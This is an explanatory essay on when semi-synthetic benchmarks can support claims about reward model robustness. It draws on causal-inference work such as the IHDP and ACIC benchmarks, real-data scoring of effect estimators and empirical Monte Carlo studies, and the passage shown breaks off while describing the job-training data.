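# When Semi-Synthetic Benchmarks Can Validate Claims about Reward Model Robustness

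## What a semi-synthetic benchmark is, and what it can be asked to show

A semi-synthetic benchmark is a test set with real inputs and simulated outcomes. Researchers take existing records, such as patients' charts or conversations with a language model, and generate the outcomes with a formula or a second model. They then know the correct answers to questions that real data leave open, and can score competing methods against them. Statisticians and machine learning researchers use this design to compare methods for estimating treatment effects. Researchers now also use it to test reward models, which are trained on comparisons between responses to score a response to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs.

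A method can do well on a semi-synthetic benchmark because it is a good method, or because its assumptions happen to match the rule that produced the outcomes. Anyone who uses the result to choose a reward model needs to know which explanation applies.

### Potential outcomes

Researchers simulate outcomes because real data never contain the comparison they care about. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) introduces the problem with two patients, Zeus and Hera, who each receive a heart transplant on January 1. Five days later, Zeus is dead and Hera is alive. If we also knew what real data can't show, that both would have been alive that day without the transplant, we could conclude that it killed Zeus and made no difference to Hera's survival.

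Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the transplant and Y(0) without it. If 1 means death and 0 means survival, Zeus has Y(1) = 1 and Y(0) = 0, while Hera has 0 for both. The hospital's records contain only Y(1) for each of them, so nobody could tell from the records whether Hera was a patient whose life the transplant had saved.

A fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program cannot also spend that year on the standard one, so one of the two test scores will be missing. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Holland also considers a light switch. Anyone can flick the switch and look, but to conclude that it controls the light, they must assume that the light would not have been going on and off by itself.

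With individual effects out of reach, statisticians estimate averages. *Causal Inference* lists both potential outcomes for 20 members of Zeus's family. Ten would die with a transplant and ten would die without one, so the average effect is zero. Yet the operation changes the outcome for 12 of them, killing six and saving six. Averages within subgroups can recover some of what the overall average hides. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the mean difference between two potential outcomes for units with given characteristics:

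τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here X stands for the covariates, meaning characteristics such as age or severity of disease.

Confounding and a lack of overlap can each make an estimate of the CATE from ordinary records unreliable. Confounding arises when the treatment and the outcome share a cause. Severe heart disease makes a patient more likely to receive a transplant and also more likely to die, so a raw comparison of death rates makes transplants look worse than they are. Analysts who have measured severity can compare patients who are equally ill. This requires overlap, meaning that every relevant combination of characteristics and treatment occurs in the data. If doctors give a transplant to every patient in critical condition, the records contain no untreated critical patients for comparison, and collecting more records from the same doctors will not help.

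Simulation avoids these problems. *Benchmarking Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Models through the Lens of Interpretability* (2022) gives the usual justification: researchers generally can't test the required conditions on real data, but if they simulate the treatments and outcomes, they can make sure the conditions hold and they also know the true CATE. *SurvHTE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for effects on survival times, takes 23 covariates from an HIV trial and 36 from a database of intensive-care patients, then simulates who received treatment and when each patient's event occurred. IHDP, which *From Text to Treatment Effects* (2024) describes as widely used, also has simulated potential outcomes.

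Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the word "semi-synthetic" more broadly. They also apply it to data from a causal model fitted to real records, and to randomized trials from which researchers have sampled patients unevenly to create confounding. The researcher's choices affect the result differently in each construction. Poinsot and colleagues observe that outcomes generated by a hand-written formula "reflect researcher-imposed assumptions rather than true causal mechanisms".

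### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A training example for a reward model consists of a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a preference label, which records which response the rater judged better. The rater may be a person or, as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes, an AI system. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts two scores into a probability:

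P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95.

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). The loss is about 0.05 if the model scores the preferred response three points above the rejected one, and about 3.05 if it scores it three points below. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

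*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, because the formula uses only the gap between scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, add that this holds even if the constant is different for each prompt. The data therefore determine how two responses to the same prompt compare, but not how responses to different prompts compare.

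The Bradley-Terry formula simplifies what raters do. According to *From Approximation to Emergence*, real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguous cases, the wording of the instructions, the raters' expertise and their disagreements about values. A benchmark designer who draws labels only from this formula leaves out those influences, except to the extent that the formula's randomness captures them.

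The loss also does not distinguish the features that led raters to prefer a response from those that tend to accompany them. If the more accurate answers in the training data are usually longer, a model can reduce its loss by rewarding length. Robustness here means staying accurate when a correlation in the training data no longer holds. Reward models for agents' behaviour face the same problem as those for text. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) describes learned rewards that collapse once the training correlations disappear or reverse.

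*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses a competing definition, which requires the score to be insensitive to attributes that have no causal influence on the true reward, such as length. This works only if somebody can say in advance which attributes are irrelevant. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example where relevance depends on the task, since readers want a summary to be more concise than creative writing. Accuracy on pairs that break a correlation is easier to measure, provided the correct labels for those pairs are known.

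### Preference labels as potential outcomes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment that a rater receives, and the label as the outcome. Every rater then has a potential label for every pair of responses they might have seen. The dataset contains only a tiny fraction of these labels, often with one rater per pair, whereas a drug trial with two arms records half of the potential outcomes.

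Confounding also carries over to preference data. A confounder there affects both what a rater sees and how the rater judges it, which distorts the relation that the model learns. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a chatbot with medical experts among its users. The experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other people would. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour jargon in answers to medical questions, whoever asks them.

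In preference data, overlap means that every relevant combination of features and rater objectives occurs. Suppose one group of raters judges helpfulness and writes ordinary requests, while another judges harmlessness and writes prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. No helpfulness rater sees a provocative prompt, so overlap fails. The label such a rater would have given is a counterfactual label, meaning the label a pair would have received under a condition that did not occur. Simulated labels fill these gaps, much as simulated outcomes fill in what would have happened to Zeus without a transplant.

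| Part of the benchmark | Treatment effects | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Kept real | Covariates | Prompt-response pairs |
| Simulated | Outcomes | Preference labels |
| Under test | Estimator | Training method |
| Quantity of interest | Treatment effect | Preference under an intervention |

Prompt-response pairs correspond only loosely to covariates. The table sets them side by side because designers keep both real, but in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's formal account the pair is the treatment. Which reading fits depends on the intervention. The pair is held fixed, as a covariate would be, when a researcher asks what would happen if a rater switched from helpfulness to harmlessness, but it changes when the researcher asks what would happen if the response were shorter.

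That difference also separates two ways of building a benchmark for reward models. In the first, the researcher leaves the texts unchanged and gets the preferences from a label generator, a formula or model that produces simulated labels. In the second, a language model rewrites a response to change one feature, such as its length, and the researcher compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. Rewriting fits the definition of a semi-synthetic benchmark only loosely, because part of the input is artificial.

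Generated labels are valid only if people would have judged the pairs the same way. Rewriting removes the missing-outcome problem for the reward model, which can score both versions and will normally give the same text the same score each time. In this respect it is close to Holland's light switch. But rewriting still assumes that the edit changed only what it was meant to change, and a rewrite meant to shorten an answer may also have made it vaguer. A change in score is also a fault only if people would not have changed their judgement too, and we cannot tell that from the scores alone.

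Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's first experiment is an example of generated labels. They took prompts and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response from 0 to 5 on qualities such as truthfulness and instruction-following. They computed each response's reward as one quarter of its truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score, and labeled the response with the higher reward as preferred. The reward model received numerical representations of the text from a Llama 3 language model, but not the two scores.

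They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs each, in which the two qualities had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. They tested robustness only on pairs in which the qualities conflict, so that one response is more truthful and the other follows the instructions better. Accuracy on those pairs was 64.5%, 62.0%, 59.7% and 57.8% respectively, where guessing would give 50%. On new pairs from the same distribution as the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%.

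### Four kinds of claim

Results like these can support conclusions of very different strength, and how realistic the simulator has to be depends on the conclusion.

An existence claim is a claim that a failure can occur, for example that a reward model can look sound on familiar data and do much worse once a correlation reverses. At a training correlation of 0.6, close to the 0.63 found in UltraFeedback as a whole, accuracy was 67.8% on familiar data and 59.7% on conflicting pairs. A single case is enough to support an existence claim. The labeling rule can weigh instruction-following exactly three times as heavily as truthfulness, even though no actual rater does, as long as a rater could follow the rule and the labels obey it.

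However, these figures don't show what causes the gap. Even the model trained without the correlation did 4.8 points worse on the conflicting pairs, probably because the two qualities partly cancel there and leave a smaller difference to detect. Attributing the rest of the gap to the correlation requires a mechanism claim, meaning a claim that changing one factor changes the failure. The relevant comparison is the drop in accuracy on conflicting pairs, from 64.5% to 57.8%, as the training correlation rises while the label rule, the number of training pairs and the architecture stay the same.

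Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also give a reason to expect the fall. A response that is better on both qualities wins whatever the weights are, so only conflicting pairs, where each response is better on one quality, contain information about the weights. If the differences in quality follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of conflicting pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 50% at a correlation of 0, about 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9.

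For a mechanism claim, then, the simulated labels must respond to the chosen factor roughly as human labels would. The argument about conflicting pairs requires that raters count both qualities in a response's favour, but it doesn't require the exact weights or even a weighted sum. If people disliked strict obedience to the instructions on some prompts, the argument would fail for those prompts, and the failure would not show up in the simulation.

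Most papers that propose a new training method make a ranking claim, which is a claim that one method is more robust than another. In a second experiment by Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, on the HH-RLHF dataset, a reward model with an added adversarial training term scored 61.3% and a plain one scored 56.7%. A ranking claim depends more on the simulator's accuracy than a claim about a mechanism does, because the two methods make different assumptions and an error in the labels may favor one of them. For example, a hypothetical method that estimates truthfulness and instruction-following separately and adds them with fixed weights would match the UltraFeedback label generator perfectly. If human raters instead reject any false answer, even one that follows the instructions, the method could lose its advantage, but correlated training data would still cause harm.

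Treatment-effect research gives reason to take this seriously. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (2021) concluded from case studies of two popular benchmarks that some estimators could be expected to do better because they matched the assumptions used to simulate the outcomes. *Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared methods on 112 semi-simulated datasets and five real ones and found that the rankings on the semi-simulated datasets did not carry over to the real ones.

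A size claim is stronger still, because it requires a gain to be about as large on human judgements as on simulated ones. In the HH-RLHF example, the adversarial model's 4.6-point lead would have to stay about the same when people supply the test labels. A simulator can rank two methods correctly and still be far off on the size of the gap. Suppose human labels differ from the simulated ones on a random fraction e of the test pairs. A model with accuracy a on simulated labels then has accuracy a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e on human ones, so one model's lead over another is multiplied by 1 − 2e. If people disagree with the simulator on a quarter of the pairs, the 4.6-point lead falls to 2.3 points, but the ranking does not change.

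Random disagreement is the easy case. The size of a gain also depends on how strong the correlation is in the developer's training data and how many of the pairs encountered in use break it. UltraFeedback has a correlation of 0.63, so by the formula above, a little under 30% of its pairs conflict. If a method made a difference only on those pairs, its gain over the whole dataset would be less than a third of its gain on them, even if every simulated label were correct.

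## How simulated outcomes decided which treatment-effect methods won

On the IHDP benchmark, a neural network called TARNet beat causal forest, a method that economists already used in applied work. TARNet's average error over 1,000 simulated runs was 0.88, compared with 3.8 for causal forest. *Doing Great at Estimating CATE?*, a 2021 workshop paper by Curth and van der Schaar, traces much of this gap to the formulas that produced the simulated outcomes, and some of it to the way researchers averaged the errors. *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth, Svensson and colleagues, 2021), which extended the workshop paper later that year, gives the same explanation.

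### Estimating two outcomes or one difference

TARNet is a neural network, while causal forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. TARNet is also an indirect estimator, meaning that it predicts each patient's outcome with and without treatment and subtracts, whereas causal forest is a direct estimator that targets the difference itself.

Write μ₁(x) for the mean outcome with treatment among patients with characteristics x, and μ₀(x) for the mean outcome without it. The CATE is then τ(x) = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x). If an indirect estimator is off by a on the treated outcome and by b on the untreated one, its error on the effect is a − b, and

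(a − b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b²

The bound depends mostly on whichever outcome is harder to predict. In theory, some direct estimators can do better, learning τ(x) about as well as if somebody had recorded Y(1) − Y(0) for every patient.

Suppose a drug lowers everyone's blood pressure by ten points, and blood pressure without the drug depends on age, weight and diet in some complicated way. An indirect estimator has to learn that complicated function twice, once with the drug and once without, while a direct estimator only has to estimate a single number, ten. If blood pressure with the drug and blood pressure without it instead follow unrelated formulas, their difference is no simpler than either one, and the direct estimator loses its advantage.

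Most simulators for treatment effects resemble the blood pressure example, according to Curth and colleagues. Their designers start with a baseline outcome and add a treatment effect, which is often a simpler function than the baseline. IHDP is an exception.

### IHDP

The Infant Health and Development Program was a randomized trial of specialist child care and home visits for premature infants with low birth weight. In 2011 the statistician Jennifer Hill turned its records into a benchmark. To imitate a study without randomization, Hill removed the treated infants whose mothers were not white. This left 747 infants, 139 treated and 608 controls, with 25 covariates each. The controls with nonwhite mothers have no treated counterparts, so overlap is incomplete.

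Hill then simulated the outcomes in several ways. The version that machine learning researchers adopted uses these formulas:

μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)β)

μ₁(x) = xβ − ω

Here β is a list of coefficients, one for each covariate. Each coefficient is zero with probability 0.6, and otherwise equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4. A is a fixed offset, and ω is set so that the average effect on the treated infants is 4. Each run of the benchmark uses a new draw of β.

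Both formulas contain the weighted sum xβ, which we call s. If we ignore the offset, raising s from 0 to 1 raises the treated outcome by 1 and the untreated outcome by about 1.7. Raising s from 3 to 4 again raises the treated outcome by 1, but it raises the untreated outcome by about 34.5. The treatment effect therefore falls by about 0.7 over the first interval and about 33.5 over the second. The effect is as hard to learn as the exponential curve, so a direct estimator does not have a simpler function to fit.

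TARNet happens to suit these formulas well. Its first layers turn the covariates into a representation that both outcome predictions share, and separate layers then predict each outcome. On IHDP, the ideal shared representation is s. Curth and van der Schaar found that TARNet consistently beat a pair of separate networks, as one would expect if sharing helped.

A forest predicts an infant's outcome by averaging the outcomes of similar infants in the training data, so it cannot follow an exponential curve that climbs steeply beyond the last few of those infants. In the runs with large variation, the forests' large errors came from the small group of infants with the highest values of s.

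How much this matters depends on the run. If β has few nonzero entries, s stays small and the exponential is close to a straight line with the same slope as the treated outcome, so the effect is almost the same for every infant. With many nonzero entries, the effect varies widely between infants. Because ω fixes only the average effect, the standard deviation of the true effect among the test infants ranged from 0.04 to 51.51 across 100 runs.

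The errors grow with the variation, so a few runs dominate the usual average. For example, a method with an error of 0.5 in 95 runs and 10 in the other five would have an average error of 0.98. A second method with errors of 0.4 and 40 in the same runs would average 2.38, even though it wins 95 runs out of 100. Similarly, on IHDP the forests did better than the networks in the runs with little variation, but those runs hardly affected the average.

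The dominant runs also look the least realistic. In them, treatment greatly harms some infants, which Curth and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with the original trial's results. In runs where effects vary little, every infant benefits. Curth and colleagues suggest scaling the errors or comparing methods run by run. *Asymmetrical Latent Representation for Individual Treatment Effect Modeling* (2025) responds to the criticism by plotting its new method's error against the variation in effects for each of the 100 runs.

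To test their explanation, Curth and van der Schaar changed only the formula for the treated outcome, adding the untreated outcome to it so that the new μ₁(x) was xβ − ω + μ₀(x). The exponential cancels when μ₀(x) is subtracted from μ₁(x), leaving an effect of xβ − ω, which is a straight line in s. The infants, their covariates, their treatments and the formula for the untreated outcome stayed the same.

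Almost all the rankings reversed. Causal forest was now the best method throughout, direct estimators generally did better, and neural networks no longer had a clear advantage over forests. This is good evidence for a mechanism claim, since the researchers changed a single formula and the ranking changed with it. But the experiment cannot separate two possible explanations for the reversal. The change made the treatment effect simpler, which helps direct estimators, and it also put the exponential into both outcomes, where the forests' errors may cancel. All the methods ran with default settings, so tuning might have narrowed some gaps.

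IHDP also penalizes methods designed to separate characteristics that predict how a patient will fare regardless of treatment from those that predict how much the treatment will help. Medical researchers make this distinction, and doctors might want a method that does too. In IHDP, however, every covariate that matters predicts both, because the same β appears in both formulas. Curth and colleagues point out that methods designed to separate the two will tend to do worse on IHDP than methods that aren't.

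### ACIC 2016

The organizers of the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Competition varied their simulator much more. They took 4,802 records with 58 covariates from the Collaborative Perinatal Project, a study of pregnancies and births, and created 77 settings that differed in outcome formula, confounding, overlap and how much treatment effects varied.

Curth and van der Schaar picked three of these settings, which all have exponential terms and differ only in how much the treatment effect varies between people. They used ten runs of each, with 4,000 records for training and 802 for testing. The table shows which strategy did better in each setting, and how many of the 77 settings have the same degree of variation as each one.

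| Variation in the effect | Better strategy in the setting tested | Settings of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | Direct | 2 |
| Low | About equal | 32 |
| High | Indirect | 43 |

If the three settings are typical, averaging over the whole competition will favor indirect estimators, because high-variation settings make up 56% of the total and settings with a constant effect less than 3%. If the organizers had reversed these proportions, direct estimators would have won. These are predictions, since Curth and van der Schaar ran only three of the 77 settings. The pattern was also much clearer for forests than for neural networks.

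A second result, that forests beat neural networks in these settings, was harder to explain, because training data were plentiful and the outcomes contained exponentials, which had hurt forests on IHDP. Curth and van der Schaar traced it to how the organizers had prepared the data. The organizers had turned 27 count variables into binary ones before applying the outcome formulas, but they gave the competing methods the original counts.

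Suppose the formula distinguishes only between women with no previous pregnancies and women with at least one. A decision tree can reproduce that rule with a single split, but a neural network given the number of pregnancies has to approximate a step with a smooth function. When Curth and van der Schaar gave both kinds of method the binary variables, the forests' errors did not change and the networks' errors fell substantially. This is a cleaner test than the one on IHDP because the outcomes stayed the same.

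Panagopoulos later ran a larger set of methods on both benchmarks, and the winners fit this account. On each of three measures that use the simulated effects, the best method on ACIC 2016 was built on boosted decision trees, which are trained in sequence to correct one another's errors. On IHDP, the best method on two of the three measures was DragonNet, a neural network that shares its first layers between outcomes much as TARNet does. *Hybrid Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) likewise reports that neither direct nor indirect estimators did consistently better across several purpose-built simulations.

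### Where the assumptions come from

Researchers who design a method often design its test too. Gentzel, Garant and Jensen (2019), in *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data*, argue that synthetic data therefore "tends to match the assumptions of the researcher running the study". For example, a researcher whose algorithm produces a causal graph will be inclined to generate the test data from one. The researcher also chooses the parameters, and can include only influences that somebody has already thought of.

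Gentzel and colleagues reviewed 111 papers on causal modelling algorithms from computer science conferences and workshops between 2014 and 2018. Of the 91 that reported an evaluation, 74 used synthetic data, and 30 of those used nothing else. Only six papers compared an algorithm's estimates with the measured effects of interventions in real data.

Gentzel and colleagues also checked whether the choice of data changes how algorithms rank. They used real software systems, where every potential outcome is observable because a researcher can run the same database query under different settings and record how long it takes each time. They compared three algorithms on measurements from three such systems and on synthetic data from causal models fitted to the same systems. Some of the rankings agreed for the network software, but they were quite different for the Postgres database. The ranking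 on synthetic data also depended on which algorithm had learned the model that generated the data. Three algorithms and three systems are enough to show that the rankings can disagree, but not to estimate how often they do.

TARNet's developers did not write IHDP's formulas, so the argument about designers does not fully explain what happened with that benchmark. Hill wrote them years earlier, mainly to compare estimates of the average effect on treated infants. Curth and van der Schaar suggest that the field may have settled on shared benchmarks to discourage people from inventing simulations that flatter their own methods. A shared benchmark removes that temptation, but everyone then has to do well on the same formula, whether or not it resembles anything in medicine, and methods that suit the formula are easier to publish. Curth and colleagues report that two influential papers introduced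 machine learning researchers to both treatment-effect estimation and the IHDP dataset, and that IHDP then appeared in almost every major-conference paper that proposed a new estimation method.

Curth and colleagues concede that real data can also favour one method over another. But they point out that a real dataset at least resembles a situation in which somebody might use the method, and that usually nobody can tell in advance which method it will favour. Neither they nor Gentzel and colleagues want researchers to give up simulation.

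IHDP is still in use. In *B-SLIM* (November 2026), Balci, van de Wiel and Hoogland tested a new method of the same name on the 100 IHDP runs. The method assumes that the treatment effect is a weighted sum of covariates and of products of pairs of covariates. Balci and colleagues also simulated their own outcomes, using some effects that fit this assumption and some that violate it, a practice Gentzel and colleagues would presumably welcome. B-SLIM beat a more flexible rival when the effect fit the assumption and lost to it when the effect was strongly nonlinear.

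### Scoring estimates on real outcomes

None of this shows how the methods perform on real outcomes. Yu and Sun (2024), in *Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?*, tried to measure this using data from 12 randomized experiments. One tested aspirin in 19,435 stroke patients, and three others covered online advertising, marketing emails and credit card payment plans. The remaining eight came from a long-running American survey that randomly varies the wording of its questions.

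Yu and Sun first set aside a random part of each experiment for evaluation. They then dropped records from the rest with a probability that depended on both the person's characteristics and the treatment, which introduced confounding into the training data. They varied the size of the training set from 1,000 to 8,000 records, the share of treated people, and the complexity of the rule for dropping records, which gave 36 combinations. They drew 100 samples of each combination from each experiment, producing 43,200 datasets on which to train 16 methods.

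Real outcomes leave the true effects unknown, so Yu and Sun needed a score that works without them. They started from the mean squared error of an estimate τ̂(x):

E[(τ̂ − τ)²] = E[τ²] + E[τ̂²] − 2E[τ̂τ]

The term E[τ²] is unknown, but it is the same for every method, so dropping it does not change the ranking. E[τ̂²] depends only on the estimates. The last term involves the true effect, but randomization provides a substitute for it. If half the participants received the treatment, the substitute for a person's effect is their outcome multiplied by 2 if they were treated and by −2 if they were not. Each of these numbers is a very poor estimate of that person's effect, but among people with the same characteristics they average to the CATE. If 60% of the treated people in a group visit a website and 40% of the untreated ones do, the average is 0.5 × 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is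 the effect. For other proportions, the multipliers are 1 divided by the probability of treatment and −1 divided by the probability of no treatment.

The resulting score, which Yu and Sun call Q, estimates E[τ̂²] − 2E[τ̂τ], and lower is better. A method that predicts no effect for anyone gets 0, so any method with a positive score is worse than predicting no effect. A method that finds exactly the right pattern but doubles every effect also gets 0.

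Because the multipliers make the score noisy, Yu and Sun used a version that reduces the noise with predicted outcomes. Randomization keeps this version correct on average even if the predictions are poor. Although the score's validity rests on randomization rather than simulation, they also used simulated outcomes to check how well the score recovers the true ranking, and agreement improved as the evaluation set grew.

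Yu and Sun found that 62% of all the estimates were worse than predicting no effect. On the datasets where predicting a single constant effect for everybody beat predicting no effect, 80% of the estimates were worse than the constant. Methods based on orthogonality combine a model of the outcome with a model of who receives treatment, so that small errors in either have little influence on the estimated effect. In theory these methods have an advantage, but they did no better than the rest, and came first only 30% of the time even though they made up nine of the 16 methods.

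The table gives some individual results for datasets where at least one method beat predicting no effect. An S-learner fits one model with treatment as an extra input, while a T-learner fits separate models for treated and untreated people. The doubly robust learner and causal forest are both orthogonality-based.

| Method | Strategy | Came first | Worse than predicting no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
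| S-learner, boosted trees | Indirect | 25.5% | 6.3% |
| DragonNet | Indirect | 12.1% | 43.8% |
| Doubly robust learner, ridge regression | Direct | 6.1% | 59.2% |
| Causal forest | Direct | 0.5% | 76.0% |
| T-learner, boosted trees | Indirect | 0.5% | 76.7% |

The distinction between direct and indirect estimators mattered a lot on IHDP but explains little here. The S-learner and the T-learner are both indirect and both use boosted trees, yet they are at opposite ends of the table. A likely reason is that an S-learner can ignore the treatment variable when it carries little information, and so predict effects close to zero, which works well if real effects are small compared with the noise.

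The headline figures depend on what Yu and Sun chose to include. Two of their 16 methods failed more than 90% of the time. By their table, excluding those two lowers the average failure rate from about 60% to about 55%. The 43,200 datasets come from only 12 experiments, and the eight survey experiments share the same kind of respondents and outcome. The results also depend on sample size. On the advertising data, one orthogonality-based method came first in 7% of cases with 1,000 training records and in 26% with 8,000.

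### Whether simulated rankings hold up

Yu and Sun measured how accurate their 16 methods are on real outcomes. They did not run the methods on IHDP or ACIC 2016, so their results don't prove that simulators rank methods wrongly. A simulator could rank a set of methods correctly even if most of them are useless in practice.

Their results agree with IHDP on one point. DragonNet, a close relative of TARNet, also did far better than causal forest on real outcomes. The case studies showed that IHDP's formulas favour such networks over causal forest, so a win on IHDP is only weak evidence that the network is better, though that conclusion can still be true.

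Panagopoulos compares how methods rank on simulated and real datasets. By the measures that use simulated effects, the three best methods were an X-learner with boosted trees (which predicts each person's missing outcome before modeling the effect), a T-learner with boosted trees, and DragonNet. None of these was among the leaders on real data, where an S-learner with boosted trees came first. Yu and Sun also found that an S-learner with boosted trees won most often, and they ranked the T-learner with boosted trees near the bottom. The two studies' real-data results therefore agree on this point and differ from the simulated rankings. However, the studies are not fully independent, since both use the same advertising and email data.

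Panagopoulos disagrees with Yu and Sun about orthogonality. Panagopoulos found that two orthogonality-based strategies, the doubly robust learner and the R-learner, had the best average ranks on real data. The disagreement may come from the scores used. Several of Panagopoulos's measures assess whether a method picks out the people who benefit most from treatment. Adding 1 to every estimated effect leaves the order of those people unchanged, but it can greatly increase the squared error, which Yu and Sun's score tracks. Real data give different rankings of methods for different purposes, so a simulator can hardly be faulted for failing to reproduce a single real ranking.

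Panagopoulos's study is also less broad than its 112 simulated datasets suggest. Of these, 100 are runs of IHDP and ten are runs of ACIC 2016, so the mismatch with real data may largely reflect the peculiarities of those two benchmarks.

One comparison in the study keeps the users and treatments the same but changes the outcomes. It uses data on nearly 14 million web users released by Criteo, an advertising company, and a second version of the dataset with simulated outcomes. Panagopoulos ran six methods on both. With simulated outcomes, the T-learner with boosted trees came first, and the S-learner and X-learner with boosted trees tied for second. With real outcomes, the X-learner with boosted trees came first, and the T-learner with boosted trees tied for second with a linear S-learner. Methods based on boosted trees remained competitive, but the winner changed. The outcomes were not the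 only difference, however, because Panagopoulos scored the simulated version against the known effects and the real version with measures that don't require known effects.

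## When a simulator fitted to real data ranks methods correctly

Hand-written formulas can favour a method by accident, as IHDP's did. The natural remedy is to fit the simulator to the data of interest. For example, an economist who wants to know whether a training programme raised earnings could use the programme's records to estimate how earnings depend on age and education, then simulate thousands of similar datasets in which the programme's effect is known. The economist would then use whichever method came closest to the known effect.

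Economists call this an empirical Monte Carlo study. Huber, Lechner and Wunsch, who coined the name in 2013, argued that the results of such a study hold in at least one relevant setting, the one the data came from. Advani, Kitagawa and Słoczyński tested that argument on two designs in *Mostly Harmless Simulations?* (2019).

In Huber and colleagues' placebo design, the researcher simulates only the treatment and keeps people's real outcomes. The researcher uses the full dataset to estimate how the chance of treatment depends on people's characteristics, then draws people at random from the untreated group and labels some of them as treated according to those chances. Since nobody in the sample received the treatment, the true effect is zero, and a method whose average estimate isn't zero is biased.

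In the structured design, which Busso, DiNardo and McCrary used in 2014, the researcher writes a formula for each variable and estimates its parameters from the data. For example, simulated people might be married as often as real ones, with earnings drawn from a bell-shaped curve whose centre depends on age and education. The researcher can calculate the true effect from the parameters. This design also covers treated people, but only as accurately as the formulas describe them.

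### How a close imitation can reverse a ranking

Suppose two methods estimate the same average effect. A method's bias is the gap between the truth and the average of its estimates over many samples, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Its variance measures how much noise each record contributes, so its estimates become steadier as the sample grows. For a sample of n records, the mean squared error combines the two:

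MSE = bias² + variance/n

Suppose n is 100. Method A has no bias and a variance of 400, so its error is 0 + 400/100 = 4. Method B has a bias of 3 and a variance of 100, so its error is 9 + 100/100 = 10, and A is the better choice. Now suppose a simulator reproduces both variances exactly but generates outcomes from a formula under which B is unbiased. In the simulator, A's error is still 4 but B's is 1, so the researcher picks B. More data would make this mistake worse. With 10,000 records, A's real error falls to 0.04 and B's stays above 9, but in the simulator B's error is 0.01 and A's is 0.04.

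Advani and colleagues conclude that a simulator is guaranteed to pick the better method only if it reproduces the biases and the order of the variances. If neither method is biased, in reality or in the simulator, the order of the variances is enough. When the biases differ, the sizes of the variances can matter too. For example, if B's bias were 1.5, its real error would be 3.25 and it would beat A. But a simulator that reproduced the biases and halved A's variance would give A an error of 2 and wrongly rank it first, even though it kept the variances in the right order.

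Both kinds of failure can arise in ordinary analyses. Advani and colleagues compare linear regression, which adds one fixed treatment effect to a formula for the outcome, with inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to untreated people who resemble the treated ones. Regression estimates have lower variance if the formula is right and outcomes vary equally in the two groups, but weighting estimates can have lower variance if outcomes vary much more among treated people. The placebo design cannot reproduce this difference in spread because its "treated" people all come from the untreated group. The structured design also loses it if the researcher's formulas give both groups the same spread.

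They drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 records each from a process with unequal variances and applied both designs to every sample. The placebo design picked the better method in 1.9% of the samples and the structured design in 3.0%, compared with 50% for choosing at random. With equal variances, the placebo design picked the better method in 97.6% of the samples and the structured design in 100%.

Advani and colleagues also tried a process in which people's characteristics affect treated and untreated outcomes differently, which biases the regression. The placebo design was then right in 2.3% of the samples and the structured design in 0.2%. They constructed these cases to make the designs fail, so the percentages don't measure how often real analyses go wrong. But one missing feature was enough to make nearly perfect designs almost always wrong. Running more simulations would not have helped,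 because it would only have made the wrong answers more precise.

### A test on job training

In the mid-1970s, the National Supported Work Demonstration offered work experience to disadvantaged Americans, including school dropouts and ex-convicts. The organizers chose participants at random from eligible people, so comparing participants with those not chosen gives an unbiased estimate of the programme's effect. For the men in the best-known version of the data, the programme raised 1978 earnings by an estimated $1,794.

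In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the randomized control group with people from national surveys, including the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). A method that adjusts properly for the differences between trainees and survey respondents should still recover the experimental estimate. Athey, Imbens and colleagues (2019) report in *Using Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for the Design of Monte Carlo Simulations* that trainees earned about $2,100 on average in 1974, while people in the CPS group earned about $14,000. A raw comparison of 1978 earnings would make the programme appear to have lowered trainees' earnings by an average of $8,500.

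Advani and colleagues used these data to test the simulators. They treated 185 trainees and 7,660 people from the CPS as a complete population and drew 1,000 samples from it, each with 100 trainees and 1,900 others. They ran seven methods on every sample and compared the estimates with $1,794 to get each method's real bias and mean squared error. Then they built both simulators from each sample, as an analyst with only that sample would, and recorded which method each simulator ranked best.

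They compared the simulators with two simpler ways of choosing a method, random selection and the bootstrap. In the bootstrap, the researcher redraws records from the original sample with replacement, reruns each method, and measures how far its new estimates fall from its original one. This requires no model of the outcomes.

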